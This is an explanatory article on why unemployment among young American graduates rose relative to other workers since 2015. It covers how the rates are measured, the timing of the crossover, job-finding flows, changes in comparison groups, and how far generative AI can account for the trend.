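# Rising unemployment among young graduates since 2015, and how far it is separate from AI

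## What is measured when young graduates are called unemployed?

For decades, young Americans with a university degree had a lower unemployment rate than the average worker. That advantage vanished around 2018 and 2019, before generative AI products existed, and by 2026 their rate was well above the average. Young graduates here are people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, the group the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks in its quarterly figures. The New York Fed (2026) put their unemployment rate at 3.6 percent in March 2019 and 5.6 percent in March 2026. Economists disagree about the cause, and their explanations include the growing number of graduates, remote work, high interest rates with weak hiring, and AI.

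Part of the disagreement comes from the unemployment rate itself. The rate is a fraction, and it can change even when nobody gains or loses a job.

### Three rates for one hundred graduates

Suppose that of 100 young graduates, 76 have a job, 4 have no job and are looking for one, and 20 are neither working nor looking, perhaps because they are travelling, ill, raising a child or tired of applying. The unemployment rate is the number looking divided by the number working or looking, which is 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. The participation rate is the share of the whole group that is working or looking, here 80 percent. The employment rate is the share of the whole group that is working, here 76 percent. The employment rate equals the participation rate multiplied by one minus the unemployment rate (0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76).

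| | Working | Looking | Neither | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 76 | 4 | 20 | 5.0% | 80% | 76% |
| Two job-seekers give up | 76 | 2 | 22 | 2.6% | 78% | 76% |
| Or: four of the 20 start looking | 76 | 8 | 16 | 9.5% | 84% | 76% |

In the second row, two people have stopped applying for jobs. The unemployment rate has almost halved, although nobody has found work, because those two no longer count as unemployed or as part of the labor force. In the last row, the rate has nearly doubled although nobody has lost a job. Falling participation can also distort comparisons between groups. Waldron argues in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* that it could account for all of the narrowing since 2006 in the unemployment gap between young Americans with and without degrees.

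The employment rate is 76 percent in every row, which makes it a useful check. But a graduate who is happily at home with a baby lowers it as much as one who stopped looking for work after repeated rejections.

A middle course is to add back the people who want a job but are not searching. US statisticians already classify some of them as "marginally attached" to the labor force, meaning that they want work, could start, and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, include every recent graduate outside the labor force who reports wanting a job, and call this group the "sidelined unemployed". They think the category matters especially for new graduates, many of whom are moving house or have not yet begun a proper search. Counting them adds nearly two percentage points to the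 unemployment rate. In the imaginary group, the two who gave up would be counted again if they still wanted work, and the rate would go back to 5 percent.

### How interviewers classify people

The American figures come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey that the Census Bureau runs for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The BLS's *How the Government Measures Unemployment* describes a sample of about 60,000 eligible households, or some 110,000 people. Interviewers contact the households in person or by phone and ask what each member did during one reference week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. A household takes part for four months, drops out for eight, and returns for the same four months a year later. Three quarters of the sample therefore stays the same from one month to the next, and half from one year to the next, which makes estimates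 of change more reliable than if every sample were new.

Interviewers never ask people whether they are unemployed. They ask a fixed series of questions about work and job search, and a computer assigns the status. The rules have some odd consequences for people leaving university:

- Any paid work in the reference week makes a person employed. A graduate who tutored for two hours and spent the other days applying for jobs is employed.
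- Unemployed people must have searched actively in the past four weeks. Sending a résumé or contacting the university careers office counts, and reading job advertisements does not.
- They must also be able to start work. A student who applies in April for a job beginning in June is outside the labor force, not unemployed.
- Someone who works in a bookshop and interviews for a post as an analyst is employed, and the interviewer does not even learn about the search.

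People looking for their first job count as unemployed. This is one reason to rely on a survey instead of unemployment benefit records, since many new graduates have never held the kind of job that would entitle them to claim. But young graduates are a small share of the 110,000 people surveyed, so their unemployment rate is much noisier than the national one.

### Who is a recent graduate?

The New York Fed's definition of recent graduates comes from its own researchers, Abel and Deitz. In *Underemployment in the Early Careers of College Graduates following the Great Recession* (2018), they chose ages 22 to 27 to capture people in roughly their first five years after graduation, since 22 is the typical age for finishing a bachelor's degree in the United States. "Recent" therefore refers to age, not graduation date. The series excludes a 31-year-old who graduated last summer but includes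 a 27-year-old who has spent five years with one employer. It also includes people with master's degrees and doctorates.

Abel and Deitz also excluded the military and anyone enrolled in school, full time or part time, because studying makes it harder to tell why a person is not working. That choice is sensible, but it means the figures omit graduates who enter law school to wait out a bad job market.

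Other studies define young graduates differently. Fairlie and Wu include only people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer enrolled. The *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, covers ages 22 to 27 and excludes people with a further degree. It includes students, but its results hold with or without them. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais compare graduates under 29 with older ones in a study of remote work reported by the Miami Herald. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on employers' records, covers hires of people aged 22 to 24. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also has a rate for graduates aged 20 to 24, which the recruitment site Academic Jobs put near 5.4 percent for April 2026.

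Each of these age bands is defensible. A narrow, young band isolates people looking for their first job but includes fewer interviews. A band that runs to 28 has a larger sample but mixes beginners with people who have several years' experience. If AI or remote work mostly harms the newest entrants, an effect that is large at ages 22 to 24 could look modest across ages 22 to 28.

### Summers and averages

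Unemployment among young graduates rises each summer, when many leave university at once. Fairlie and Wu found rates in June, July and August nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year, a gap as large as the whole rise between March 2019 and March 2026. Comparing an unadjusted July figure with an unadjusted March figure would therefore make a seasonal rise look like a worsening job market.

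Statisticians can correct for seasonal swings in several ways. Seasonal adjustment estimates the usual pattern from past years and subtracts it. The New York Fed does this and then averages over three months, according to Poleg's *Graduate unemployment*, which republishes the series and warns that later releases may revise recent values. The Economic Policy Institute instead averages over twelve months. This cancels out the seasonal pattern, because every calendar month appears once, and gives a much larger sample.

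Long averages respond slowly, however. If the true rate jumps by 1.2 points in one month and stays there, a twelve-month average rises by 0.1 points in the first month and takes a full year to show the whole jump. A three-month average shows it by the third month. Fairlie and Wu were interested in the summer of 2026 in particular, so they compared it with earlier summers instead.

### What underemployment adds

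A graduate who gives up on finding an office job and takes one in a café counts as employed, just as one who found an office job does. The underemployment rate is meant to capture this difference by measuring the share of employed graduates whose jobs do not usually require a degree. If 32 of the 76 working graduates in the imaginary hundred held such jobs, the rate would be 42 percent. According to New York Fed figures in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a local news report, 42.5 percent of employed young graduates were underemployed in the third quarter of 2026, while unemployment had fallen to 5.2 percent.

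Unemployment and underemployment can move in opposite directions for years. Abel and Deitz found that between mid-2011 and mid-2014, unemployment among recent graduates fell while underemployment rose above 46 percent, so graduates were finding jobs, but not necessarily good ones.

The hard part of measuring underemployment is deciding which jobs "require" a degree. Abel and Deitz used O*NET, a Department of Labor database in which people who know an occupation state what education a new hire would need. They counted an occupation as a college job if more than half of these people answered a bachelor's degree or higher. Few occupations fall near the 50 percent line, so the exact threshold matters little. Underemployed graduates do a wide range of work, some of it skilled and well paid. Only about 9 percent of recent graduates, or a fifth of the underemployed, were in low-skilled service jobs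 in the years after the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009.

Other ways of measuring underemployment give very different rates. *Rethinking Underemployment*, from the Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce, lists published estimates from 25 to 52 percent. Among full-time workers aged 25 to 54 with bachelor's degrees, it finds a rate of 37 percent using the government's list of typical entry requirements, and 24 percent when it counts an occupation as graduate work if degree holders are its largest group.

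The 52 percent at the top of the range comes from Strada Education's *Talent Disrupted* (2024) and refers to graduates one year after finishing. Wildavsky (2026), in *The Misplaced Panic Over “Underemployed” College Graduates*, objects that the study leaves out everyone who went on to a graduate or professional degree, including future doctors and lawyers. This group makes up 38 percent of all bachelor's holders. The objection is a good one, and it applies most strongly to Strada's figure of 45 percent for ten years after graduation, when most of those people have finished their training. A change over time measured by the same method is more informative than any single level.

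"Underemployment" can also refer to the official U-6 rate, as it does in NCRC's *Black and Hispanic College Graduates Face a Tougher Job Market* (2026). That rate adds discouraged workers and part-time workers who want full-time jobs to the unemployed. A graduate working full-time in a café is underemployed by the New York Fed's definition but not by this one.

### Compared with whom?

A rate of 5.6 percent is neither high nor low until someone sets it beside another. Four comparisons are common.

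Comparing young graduates with *all workers* shows whether they run a greater risk of unemployment than the typical person in the workforce. Most headlines use this comparison, but it is a loose one because the typical worker is older and more experienced. The benchmark also shifts as the workforce ages, even if nothing changes for graduates. The New York Fed defines "all workers" as people aged 16 to 65 who are not in school, whereas the official national rate includes students and has no upper age limit.

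*Older graduates* hold the same qualification and differ mainly in experience. A widening gap between their unemployment rate and that of young graduates suggests that inexperience has become a bigger disadvantage, as one would expect if employers were replacing entry-level work or avoiding people who need training. A slump across all graduate occupations would barely change the gap, since it would raise both groups' unemployment rates.

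With *young people without degrees* as the benchmark, age is held roughly constant and the question becomes whether a degree still protects against unemployment. It does: in the second quarter of 2026, Wildavsky notes, the rate for 22-to-27-year-olds without degrees was 7.2 percent, against 5.6 percent for graduates. The gap has narrowed, but a gap can narrow because graduates do worse, because the others do better, or because some of the others stop looking. The Cleveland Fed's *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market* (2025) found unusually high unemployment among the graduates and unusually low unemployment among young workers with only a high-school education. (Readers of the New York Fed's chart sometimes mistake this line for young workers in general, as the blog Conversable Economist does.)

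Finally, today's graduates can be compared with earlier cohorts of graduates at the same age. Whether they are worse off depends heavily on the year chosen. Their unemployment rate in 2026 looks high compared with 2019 but low compared with 2011, when it passed 7 percent in the aftermath of the Great Recession. The cohorts also differ somewhat, because a larger share of young people now gets a degree.

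### Why the first year matters

Employers become less willing to hire inexperienced people when business is weak, as The New York Times reported in March 2026, so a slowdown hurts beginners disproportionately. Lisa Kahn (2010) and Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) studied people who left university during recessions. Abel and Deitz summarize this research as showing that a bad start can depress earnings over the long term, by amounts that vary greatly with ability and field of study. The quality of the first job is one likely reason. Strada Education reports that 73 percent of graduates who start out underemployed are still underemployed ten years later, though some of that must reflect who takes such jobs, and Abel and Deitz found that underemployment was temporary for many graduates. The recession studies are better evidence of cause, since students have little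 control over the economy in the year they finish. It is less certain that they apply to 2026, because the United States is not in a recession, even if it feels like one to young graduates, as the Harvard labor economist Larry Katz put it, quoted in Entrepreneur's *How Today's Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*.

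## When did young American graduates fall behind other workers?

The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, which the bank updates every quarter, has unemployment rates going back to 1990. For most of that time, graduates of all ages had the lowest rate, followed by young graduates, the workforce as a whole, and young people without degrees. In *42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don’t need a degree*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted only eight months between 1990 and 2018 in which young graduates had a higher unemployment rate than the workforce as a whole. Their rate has been higher in every month since January 2021.

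Young graduates' advantage over other workers used to be largest when the economy was at its worst. In mid-2010 about 7 percent of young graduates were unemployed, against nearly 10 percent of all workers. Olson (2026) explains in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* that recessions first cut jobs in construction and manufacturing, which rely heavily on workers without degrees. The 2010 gap was the widest since 1990. Olson calls it the widest ever, but the Economic Policy Institute, whose figures start in 1979, reports a wider gap of 3.9 points in the autumn of 1983.

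Comparing dates late in long expansions is therefore a better way to see whether young graduates' advantage was eroding. On the Institute's twelve-month averages, their unemployment rate was 1.7 points below the general rate in January 1990, 1.3 points below at the end of 2000, 1.0 below at the end of 2006 and 0.2 below at the end of 2018. The gap widened to 2.2 points at the end of 1997, but most of the advantage had gone before 2019.

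### The rate fell between 2015 and 2019

People often confuse a rise in unemployment among young graduates with a rise relative to everyone else's. The table gives the Economic Policy Institute's averages for three calendar years and for the twelve months to March 2026. Unlike the New York Fed, the Institute includes students among its young graduates and excludes anyone with a degree above a bachelor's.

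| | Young graduates | All workers | Young people without degrees | Young graduates minus all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.5% | 5.3% | 9.2% | −0.8 points |
| 2019 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 6.0% | +0.1 |
| 2022 | 4.1% | 3.6% | 6.6% | +0.5 |
| Year to March 2026 | 5.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | +1.0 |

Between 2015 and 2019, the unemployment rate for young graduates fell by 0.7 points. The general rate fell by 1.6 points and the rate for young people without degrees by 3.2, so young graduates lost their advantage because other people's prospects improved faster than theirs. The twelve-month average for young graduates rose only once between 2015 and the pandemic, from 3.5 percent in late summer 2018 to 4.0 percent in August 2019. It then slipped back to 3.8 percent, while the general rate continued to fall slowly.

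The unemployment rate for young graduates was 5.3 percent in both the year to January 2015 and the year to March 2026, while the general rate fell from 6.1 to 4.3 percent between those dates. On these figures, graduate unemployment has risen since 2015 only relative to the general rate. Since 2019, the graduate rate itself has also risen.

Unemployment has risen faster among young graduates than among workers overall since the middle of 2023. The pandemic had pushed the twelve-month average up to 9.4 percent for young graduates and 8.7 percent overall in March 2021, and the recovery brought the graduates' rate down to 4.0 percent by July 2023. Since then, their rate has risen by 1.3 percentage points and the general rate by 0.7. Young graduates now have a higher rate than in the worst months of the slumps that followed the recessions of 1990 and 2001, although the general rate is much lower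 than it was then.

Most of the narrowing in the unemployment gap between young graduates and young people without degrees came before 2019. The Institute writes that the gap has held at around 2 points, but its figures support this only for recent years, since they put the gap at 4.7 points in 2015 and 2.2 in 2019. Waldron, using the same survey, finds a gap of 3.8 points in 2006, 2.4 in 2019 and 1.9 in early 2025. Since March 2024, unemployment has risen more among young people without degrees (1.2 points) than among young graduates (0.8), which counts against any explanation that applies only to people with degrees.

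Older graduates have been much less affected. Among Americans aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, the unemployment rate was 2.8 percent in April 2026, according to official figures that Olson cites. That group includes some young graduates, so the rate for older ones alone must be slightly lower.

### October 2018, February 2019 or July 2019?

Writers who use the same survey give different dates for when young graduates' unemployment rate rose above the general rate. Mark Skinner, writing for SSTI, a nonprofit that works on regional innovation, gives October 2018. Will Raderman, in a guest post for the research group Employ America, gives late 2018. Olson gives February 2019, and the Economic Policy Institute's table first shows a higher rate for young graduates in July 2019.

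Much of the difference arises because longer averages respond more slowly to change. Skinner and Raderman use the New York Fed's three-month averages, while Olson averages over twelve months. If the monthly gap changed sign in October 2018, an average of the twelve months to February 2019 would include seven months from before the change and five from after.

That does not explain why the crossover dates differ by five months when both series are twelve-month averages. The likely reason is that the Institute's rate for all workers, unlike the New York Fed's, includes students, many of them teenagers, whose unemployment is high. Including them raises the overall rate, so the graduate rate took longer to exceed it.

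The gap was also tiny at the time. If a month's survey reached 3,000 young graduates who were working or looking for work, a tenth of a point would represent three people. Revisions to recent values can change a rate by that much, and much larger swings also occur. Lichtenberg reports a record gap of 1.8 points in April 2025, but Waldron, who rebuilt the series from the survey's raw records, found a gap of only 0.4 points in June 2025. The two calculations may differ in detail, but a single month's figure is still weak evidence.

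Skinner says that young graduates have had the higher unemployment rate "ever since" October 2018, but Lichtenberg counts an unbroken run only from January 2021. Raderman more carefully says that young graduates have "generally" done worse since late 2018, including in the run-up to the pandemic and again from early 2021. In 2020 both rates shot up, and the difference between them was small enough to change sign. It is best to say that young graduates fell behind between the autumn of 2018 and the summer of 2019.

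### Unemployment and underemployment side by side

The New York Fed put unemployment in the first quarter of 2026 at 5.7 percent among young graduates and about 4.2 percent among all workers. Underemployment among young graduates was 41.5 percent. In June the two unemployment rates were 5.7 and 4.1 percent. The rate for young graduates fell to 5.2 percent in the third quarter, its lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases*. That was about one point above the official rate for the whole workforce in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rate little changed at 4.2 percent in September 2026*, though the official rate includes students. Fairlie and Wu also found no spike in the summer of 2026.

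One good quarter does not establish a recovery, and underemployment rose slightly in the same release. Some graduates may have stopped waiting for an office job and taken whatever work was available, but the published rates cannot show whether the same people moved from unemployment to underemployment.

The share of young graduates in jobs that do not need a degree has not risen since 2015, which suggests that they have not been losing ground steadily since then. The New York Fed's measure of this underemployment peaked at about 46 percent in December 2013. The September 2015 figure (New York Fed 2016) was still higher than the 2026 figure.

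| New York Fed series | Unemployment | Underemployment |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | just below 5% | 44.1% |
| End of 2023 | 4.8% | 40.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7% | 41.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.2% | 42.5% |

Underemployment rose during the pandemic, to 43.4 percent in October 2020, and then fell. At the end of 2023, the New York Fed noted that it was below its pre-pandemic level. It has since risen by about two points, but the Economic Policy Institute observes that it was higher as recently as 2017 than it is now.

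The underemployment rate covers only graduates who have jobs, so it leaves out those who stay unemployed while they hold out for a better offer. It could therefore fall just because people are waiting longer. Combining it with the unemployment rate is a way to check. In September 2015, just under 5 percent of young graduates in the labor force were unemployed, and 44.1 percent of the remaining 95 percent were underemployed, so about 47 percent had either no job or one that did not need their degree. That combined share was 43 percent at the end of 2023 and between 45 and 46 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

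The combined share improved for several years and then got worse, though it is still not as bad as in 2015. This looks like a real worsening since 2023, when the level of graduate unemployment also began to climb, rather than one long deterioration.

### What the early date rules out

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in September 2023 only 3.7 percent of American firms reported using AI in a Census Bureau survey, as Raderman points out. Generative AI therefore cannot have caused young graduates to lose their advantage, whether that happened in 2018 or 2019.

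The same argument counts against other explanations. Most office workers who went remote did so in 2020, and interest rates rose steeply in 2022, so neither can explain the crossing. Olson argues that the early start supports the remote-work explanation, because the climb began well before AI took hold, but it also began a year before the pandemic. That leaves slow causes for the years before 2020, such as the growing number of graduates, a better-educated workforce to compare them with, and changes among young people without degrees.

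The gap has kept growing since it passed zero, a point with no special significance in the labor market. By the Economic Policy Institute's figures, young graduates' position relative to all workers worsened by 1.8 points between 2015 and the year to March 2026. Half of that, 0.9 points, came before the pandemic, another 0.4 came between 2019 and 2022, and 0.5 came after that. A cause that arrived in 2023 could account for some or all of the last 0.5 points, but not the rest.

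The gap moved against young graduates by a little over 0.2 points a year from 2015 to 2019 and by about 0.15 points a year after 2022. Sceptics of an AI effect can therefore argue that the change did not speed up when the new technology appeared. Economists call a divergence that began before its supposed cause a pre-trend. A study that attributed the whole change between 2015 and 2026 to AI would include years of change that happened without it.

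But this reasoning assumes that the old trend would have continued at the same pace, and there is good reason to doubt that. The years from 2015 to 2019 were a long recovery. Young graduates' advantage normally shrinks in a recovery, as people without degrees get their jobs back, and grows when unemployment rises. It grew from 1.7 points to 2.6 between the start of 1990 and the end of 1992, and from 1.0 to about 2.7 between the end of 2007 and 2010. General unemployment has been rising slowly since 2023, so on that pattern young graduates should have regained some of their lost ground, but they lost more. This is the best reason in the aggregate figures to think that something new has been working against them.

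The early 2000s are the exception, and they may be the closest parallel to the widening since 2023. As the dot-com boom collapsed, the young graduates' advantage shrank from 1.3 points at the end of 2000 to 0.7 a year later, then recovered to 1.5 by the autumn of 2003. A slump concentrated in office work can evidently hurt young graduates more than other workers for a while, without any technology taking over their tasks. The recent widening has lasted longer and has not yet reversed, but weak white-collar hiring would produce the same pattern in these figures as AI would.

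## Are graduates finding work more slowly, or did the comparison groups change?

An unemployment rate can rise because more people become unemployed or because people stay unemployed longer. In November 2025, Cleveland Fed economists Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak published measurements of both for Americans aged 22 to 27, comparing those with at least a bachelor's degree to those with only a high-school education. They found that young graduates become unemployed about as often as they did before 2000 but stay unemployed longer. Waldron and others, using the same survey, put more weight on young people without degrees, many of whom have stopped looking for work.

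### Entering and leaving unemployment

Suppose that the number of people who become unemployed each month equals a share *s* of those in work. Some have lost a job, and others have just left university and started to look. Suppose also that a share *f* of the unemployed leave unemployment each month. With E people working and U unemployed, s × E people enter and f × U people leave. Unemployment stays level when the two flows are equal, and the unemployment rate, U / (E + U), is then

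u = s / (s + f)

For graduates between 1976 and 2000, Cline and Kaymak put *s* at 1.8 percent and *f* at 47.0 percent, so *u* is 1.8 / 48.8, or 3.7 percent. The table gives the same calculation for both groups and both periods.

| | Entry per month | Exit per month | Unemployment rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates, 1976–2000 | 1.8% | 47.0% | 3.7% |
| Young graduates, year to June 2025 | 1.9% | 37.1% | 4.9% |
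| Young high-school graduates, 1976–2000 | 3.9% | 41.2% | 8.6% |
| Young high-school graduates, year to June 2025 | 3.9% | 41.5% | 8.6% |

The high-school group changed little. Graduates still enter unemployment half as often as high-school graduates, but they used to leave it faster and now leave it more slowly. If their exit rate had stayed at 47.0 percent, today's entry rate would give an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent, so slower exit accounts for about 1.0 point of the 1.2-point rise. Assuming a constant monthly exit rate *f* within each period, their average spell of unemployment, 1/*f* months, rose from 2.1 months in the earlier period to 2.7 in the later one.

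The formula is approximate. It puts the gap between the two groups at 5.0 points before 2000, which fits the published figures, but at 3.7 points in the year to June 2025, when the published gap was about 2.5. The 4.9 percent estimate for graduates matches the Economic Policy Institute's rate for the same twelve months, so the error is probably in the high-school estimate. An entry rate of 3.3 percent for the high-school group, instead of 3.9, would remove it. Errors of that size are not surprising, because interviews a month apart miss short spells of unemployment and the flows in and out are never exactly equal.

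The Cleveland Fed's press release *Young college graduates are losing one of their biggest advantages* gives slower job finding as the main reason for high unemployment among young graduates. The arithmetic supports this for the graduates' own unemployment rate, but slower job finding explains only about half of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups.

### Finding a job or giving up

People leave unemployment when they find a job or stop looking for one, and the exit rates in the table include both. A group whose members soon stop looking would have a high exit rate despite poor job prospects.

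The survey returns to the same households in consecutive months, so Cline and Kaymak could separate unemployed people who found work from those who left the labor force. Graduates' job-finding rate has fallen since about 2000. The rate for people with a high-school education dropped during the long slump after 2008 and then recovered, and the two rates met around 2019. The share of the unemployed who leave the labor force each month rose in parallel in both groups, so it cannot explain why graduates lost their lead.

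They also estimated exit rates with a method that the economist Robert Shimer published in 2005. If 100 people were unemployed last month and 60 people this month have been unemployed for longer than a month, then 40 of the original 100 must have left unemployment. This method counts short spells of unemployment that monthly interviews miss, but it does not show whether the 40 found jobs, and the data it needs start only in 1994. The graduates' exit rate also fell relative to the high-school rate with this method.

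The direction of the long-run trends in exit rates is more certain than the dates when they turned. Each point on the trend lines averages the nearest half of the sample, about 25 years of data, so the lines can't date a turning point to a particular year. The graduates' exit rate rose until 2000, the height of the dot-com boom, so some decline after that was likely, but the fall has now lasted through several expansions.

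Cline and Kaymak argue that the tight labor market after the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation, because it should have raised the high-school job-finding rate to the graduates' level, but the graduates' rate fell instead. They suspect that the number of graduates kept growing after demand had stopped shifting towards them. According to Business Journal Daily's *Job Advantage for College Grads Shrinks, Economic Adviser Says*, Kaymak later said that people with two-year degrees, technical training or some college have also found jobs faster than four-year graduates since about 2019. Kaymak thought AI might have sped up the decline but could not explain a trend that began around 2000.

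Conversable Economist's *Are the Entry Level Jobs Drying Up for Young Adults* (2025) raises a different objection. The graduate and high-school unemployment rates have converged since 2010 mostly because the high-school rate shot up in the Great Recession and then came back down. The gap between them was also fairly small in the late 1970s, late 1980s and late 1990s.

The Economic Policy Institute's series, which covers everyone aged 22 to 27 without a four-year degree, allows a rough check. The gap was 3.6 points at the end of 2006, 8.2 in mid-2010 and 1.8 in March 2026. About 4.6 points of the 6.4-point fall since 2010 therefore only reversed the widening during the recession. The other 1.8 points took the gap below its 2006 level, and it is also well below the roughly 3 points of 1999, so the objection explains much of the narrowing but not all of it.

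### People without degrees who left the labor force

Waldron thinks even the new part has little to do with graduates. Waldron compared 2006 with the first half of 2025, using the same broad group of young people without a four-year degree.

| | 2006 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, non-graduates minus graduates | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Participation rate, young graduates | 86.3% | 85.5% |
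| Participation rate, young non-graduates | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Employment rate, graduates minus non-graduates | 10.6 points | 10.7 points |

The unemployment gap halved, yet graduates are as far ahead in the share who have a job as they were nineteen years earlier.

Combining Waldron's participation rates with the Institute's unemployment rates shows roughly how both explanations can be true. The employment rate fell from about 83 to 81 percent for graduates and from about 73 to 71 percent for non-graduates. More than half of the graduates' decline came from higher unemployment. Unemployment among non-graduates was slightly lower than in 2006, so their whole decline came from more people neither working nor looking for work.

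In *College grads struggle to find jobs. Non-grads are giving up*, Fox reports the same pattern for ages 25 to 29. Over the past decade, the participation gap between graduates and non-graduates widened by almost exactly as much as the unemployment gap shrank. Fox avoided the 22-to-27 band partly because the Census Bureau slightly alters ages in the public records to protect respondents, which distorts figures for younger people more. The employment rate of non-graduates in their late twenties is 1.7 percentage points lower than before the pandemic, which leaves about 240,000 more of them without jobs, including about 135,000 who are outside the labor force.

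Falling participation lowers the unemployment rate only if the people who leave the labor force are more likely than average to be unemployed. If 100 people leave and seven of them would otherwise have been unemployed, a 7 percent rate stays at 7 percent.

Waldron's breakdown of why non-graduates were not participating does not settle this point. Illness or disability and "other" reasons grew by about as much as participation fell. More non-graduates were studying and fewer were looking after a home or family, and these changes roughly cancelled out. Discouragement about jobs hardly mattered. People in poor health probably did have above-average unemployment when they were looking for work, which would support Waldron, but the figures do not show how far above average. Waldron says only that the participation change "could account for" the convergence, and the evidence does not support a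 stronger claim.

### Same age, different stage

Comparing people of the same age is also flawed, particularly for the period since 2022. A 22-year-old graduate is often looking for a first job, while a 22-year-old who left school at 18 may have been working for four years. Macro Mostly's *Measuring Grad Unemployment Properly* points out that even in the strong labor markets of 2018–19 and 2022–23, 22-year-old graduates had a higher unemployment rate than non-graduates of the same age. The Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce found that from 2022 to 2024, people with bachelor's degrees did not have the lowest unemployment of any education group until their late twenties.

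Since the recent hiring slowdown began, unemployment has risen mainly at ages 18 to 22 among non-graduates and from age 23 among graduates. A comparison of 22-to-27-year-olds therefore includes the graduates' increase but misses most of the increase among non-graduates.

A fairer method is to compare people who have just left college with people who have just left high school. *What the Headlines Get Wrong about the Job Market for College Grads* (Yarnell, 2025) summarizes such a comparison by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times. Since 2022, the unemployment rate among newcomers to the American labor market has risen by 1.3 percentage points for graduates and 2.4 points for those without a degree. Non-graduates started from a higher rate, so the difference between the two increases would be smaller in proportional terms, but the comparison gives no sign that the slowdown is specific to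 graduates.

This correction does not help with the years before 2019. Hiring was strong then, and graduates lost ground anyway.

### Young people in general

Ozimek and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, argue in *AI and Young Adult Jobs* that economists should be explaining a problem of age rather than education. Employment rates among 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen both for people with degrees and for people without, and slightly more for those without. Leaving out students, in case more non-graduates had gone back to college, made the non-graduates look a little worse still. Young people of every education level were trailing the rest of the workforce.

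They doubt that AI is the common cause, because too few young workers hold the less-skilled jobs it could plausibly replace. Customer service representatives made up 2.7 percent of employed 22-to-25-year-olds from 2018 to 2021, and data entry workers made up 0.2 percent.

A reader commenting on the newsletter version, Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, saw a gap in this reasoning. Graduates who cannot find graduate work can take jobs that do not need a degree, displacing people who have no lower-level jobs to move into. Losses among non-graduates would then be a side effect of graduates' trouble finding work.

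The objection is sound in principle, and the rise in graduate underemployment since 2023 fits it, but the rise looks too small. Underemployment rose by 1.2 points between the end of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, and graduates hold a little under a third of the jobs held by people aged 22 to 27. The extra graduates in non-graduate work would therefore take up about half a percent of the jobs held by non-graduates of that age. Over the same period, the non-graduates' employment rate fell by 1.6 points, or more than 2 percent of their jobs. Even if each extra graduate displaced one non-graduate, that would explain only about a quarter of the loss.

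Rising teenage unemployment seems at first to strengthen the case that the problem is age. According to Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, the unemployment rate of 15-to-18-year-olds has risen by 4 percentage points from its post-pandemic low, compared with 1.5 points for recent graduates. Three quarters of working teenagers had jobs in restaurants and hotels, shops, leisure, or health and social care, and at most 8 percent were in the occupations most exposed to AI.

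The share of teenagers with a job rose sharply after 2021, peaked in early 2023 and then returned to about its pre-pandemic level. The employment rate of young adults, by contrast, barely regained its pre-pandemic level before it fell again. The rise in teenage unemployment may therefore be mostly a return to normal, and it is much weaker evidence than the figures for non-graduates in their twenties.

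### The general unemployment rate

The other comparison group, all workers, has also changed. Older and better-educated people have lower unemployment rates, so the overall rate falls as their share of the workforce grows, even if no individual's risk of unemployment changes. The Economic Policy Institute uses this shift to explain why young graduates lost their advantage over the average worker. The share of American workers with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 18.4 percent in 1980 to 41.9 percent in 2026.

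In *Demographic Changes and the Unemployment Rate*, written for the Atlanta Fed, Fang and Mohnen (2025) measured how demographic change had affected the general unemployment rate. They divided the labor force into 120 groups by age, education, race and gender, held each group's unemployment rate at its 2025 average, and let only the sizes of the groups change. They found that demographic change had lowered the general rate by about 0.4 percentage points over 30 years. Without it, the rate in August 2025 would have been 4.7 percent instead of 4.3.

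According to the Institute's figures, the unemployment rate for young graduates was 1.6 points below the general rate in August 1996 and 0.7 points above it in August 2025. Demographic change explains about a sixth of that 2.3-point swing. Most of its effect came between 2000 and 2010, when the baby boomers were reaching their late fifties, and Fang and Mohnen find that it has dwindled since. Very little of the effect therefore came after 2015, when young graduates fell behind.

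Over a longer period the effect is larger. The San Francisco Fed's *What's Behind the Declining Trend Unemployment Rate* (2026) estimates that unemployment, after removing the ups and downs of the business cycle, fell from 7.8 percent in 1976 to 4.8 percent in 2024. Rising education accounts for 1.1 percentage points of the fall and ageing for 0.7. So a better-educated, older workforce can explain much of the slow decline since the late 1970s, but it is a poor explanation for the last ten years.

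### What holds up in every comparison

Cline and Kaymak's results are compatible with Waldron's because a job-finding rate covers only people who are looking for work, while an employment rate covers everyone in the group. If non-graduates with poor prospects left the labor force, those still searching would be more employable, and the high-school job-finding rate would overstate how well the whole group was doing. This could help explain why that rate held up while participation fell.

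Changes in the comparison groups cannot explain why graduates' own job-finding rate fell, because that fall is measured against earlier graduates. The mix of people who get degrees has also changed, but unemployed young graduates do leave unemployment more slowly than their predecessors.

The Economic Policy Institute's more optimistic account of recent years depends on the starting date. It attributes 98 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2024 and 2026 to more of them joining the labor force, because their employment rate held steady. But that rate had already dropped by 1.2 points between July 2023 and March 2024. Counting from July 2023, when graduates' unemployment rate was at its lowest, unemployment rose by 1.3 points and the employment rate fell by 1.2, so higher participation explains almost none of the increase. Ozimek and Goldschlag also found that graduates'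 participation was about where it had been in mid-2023.

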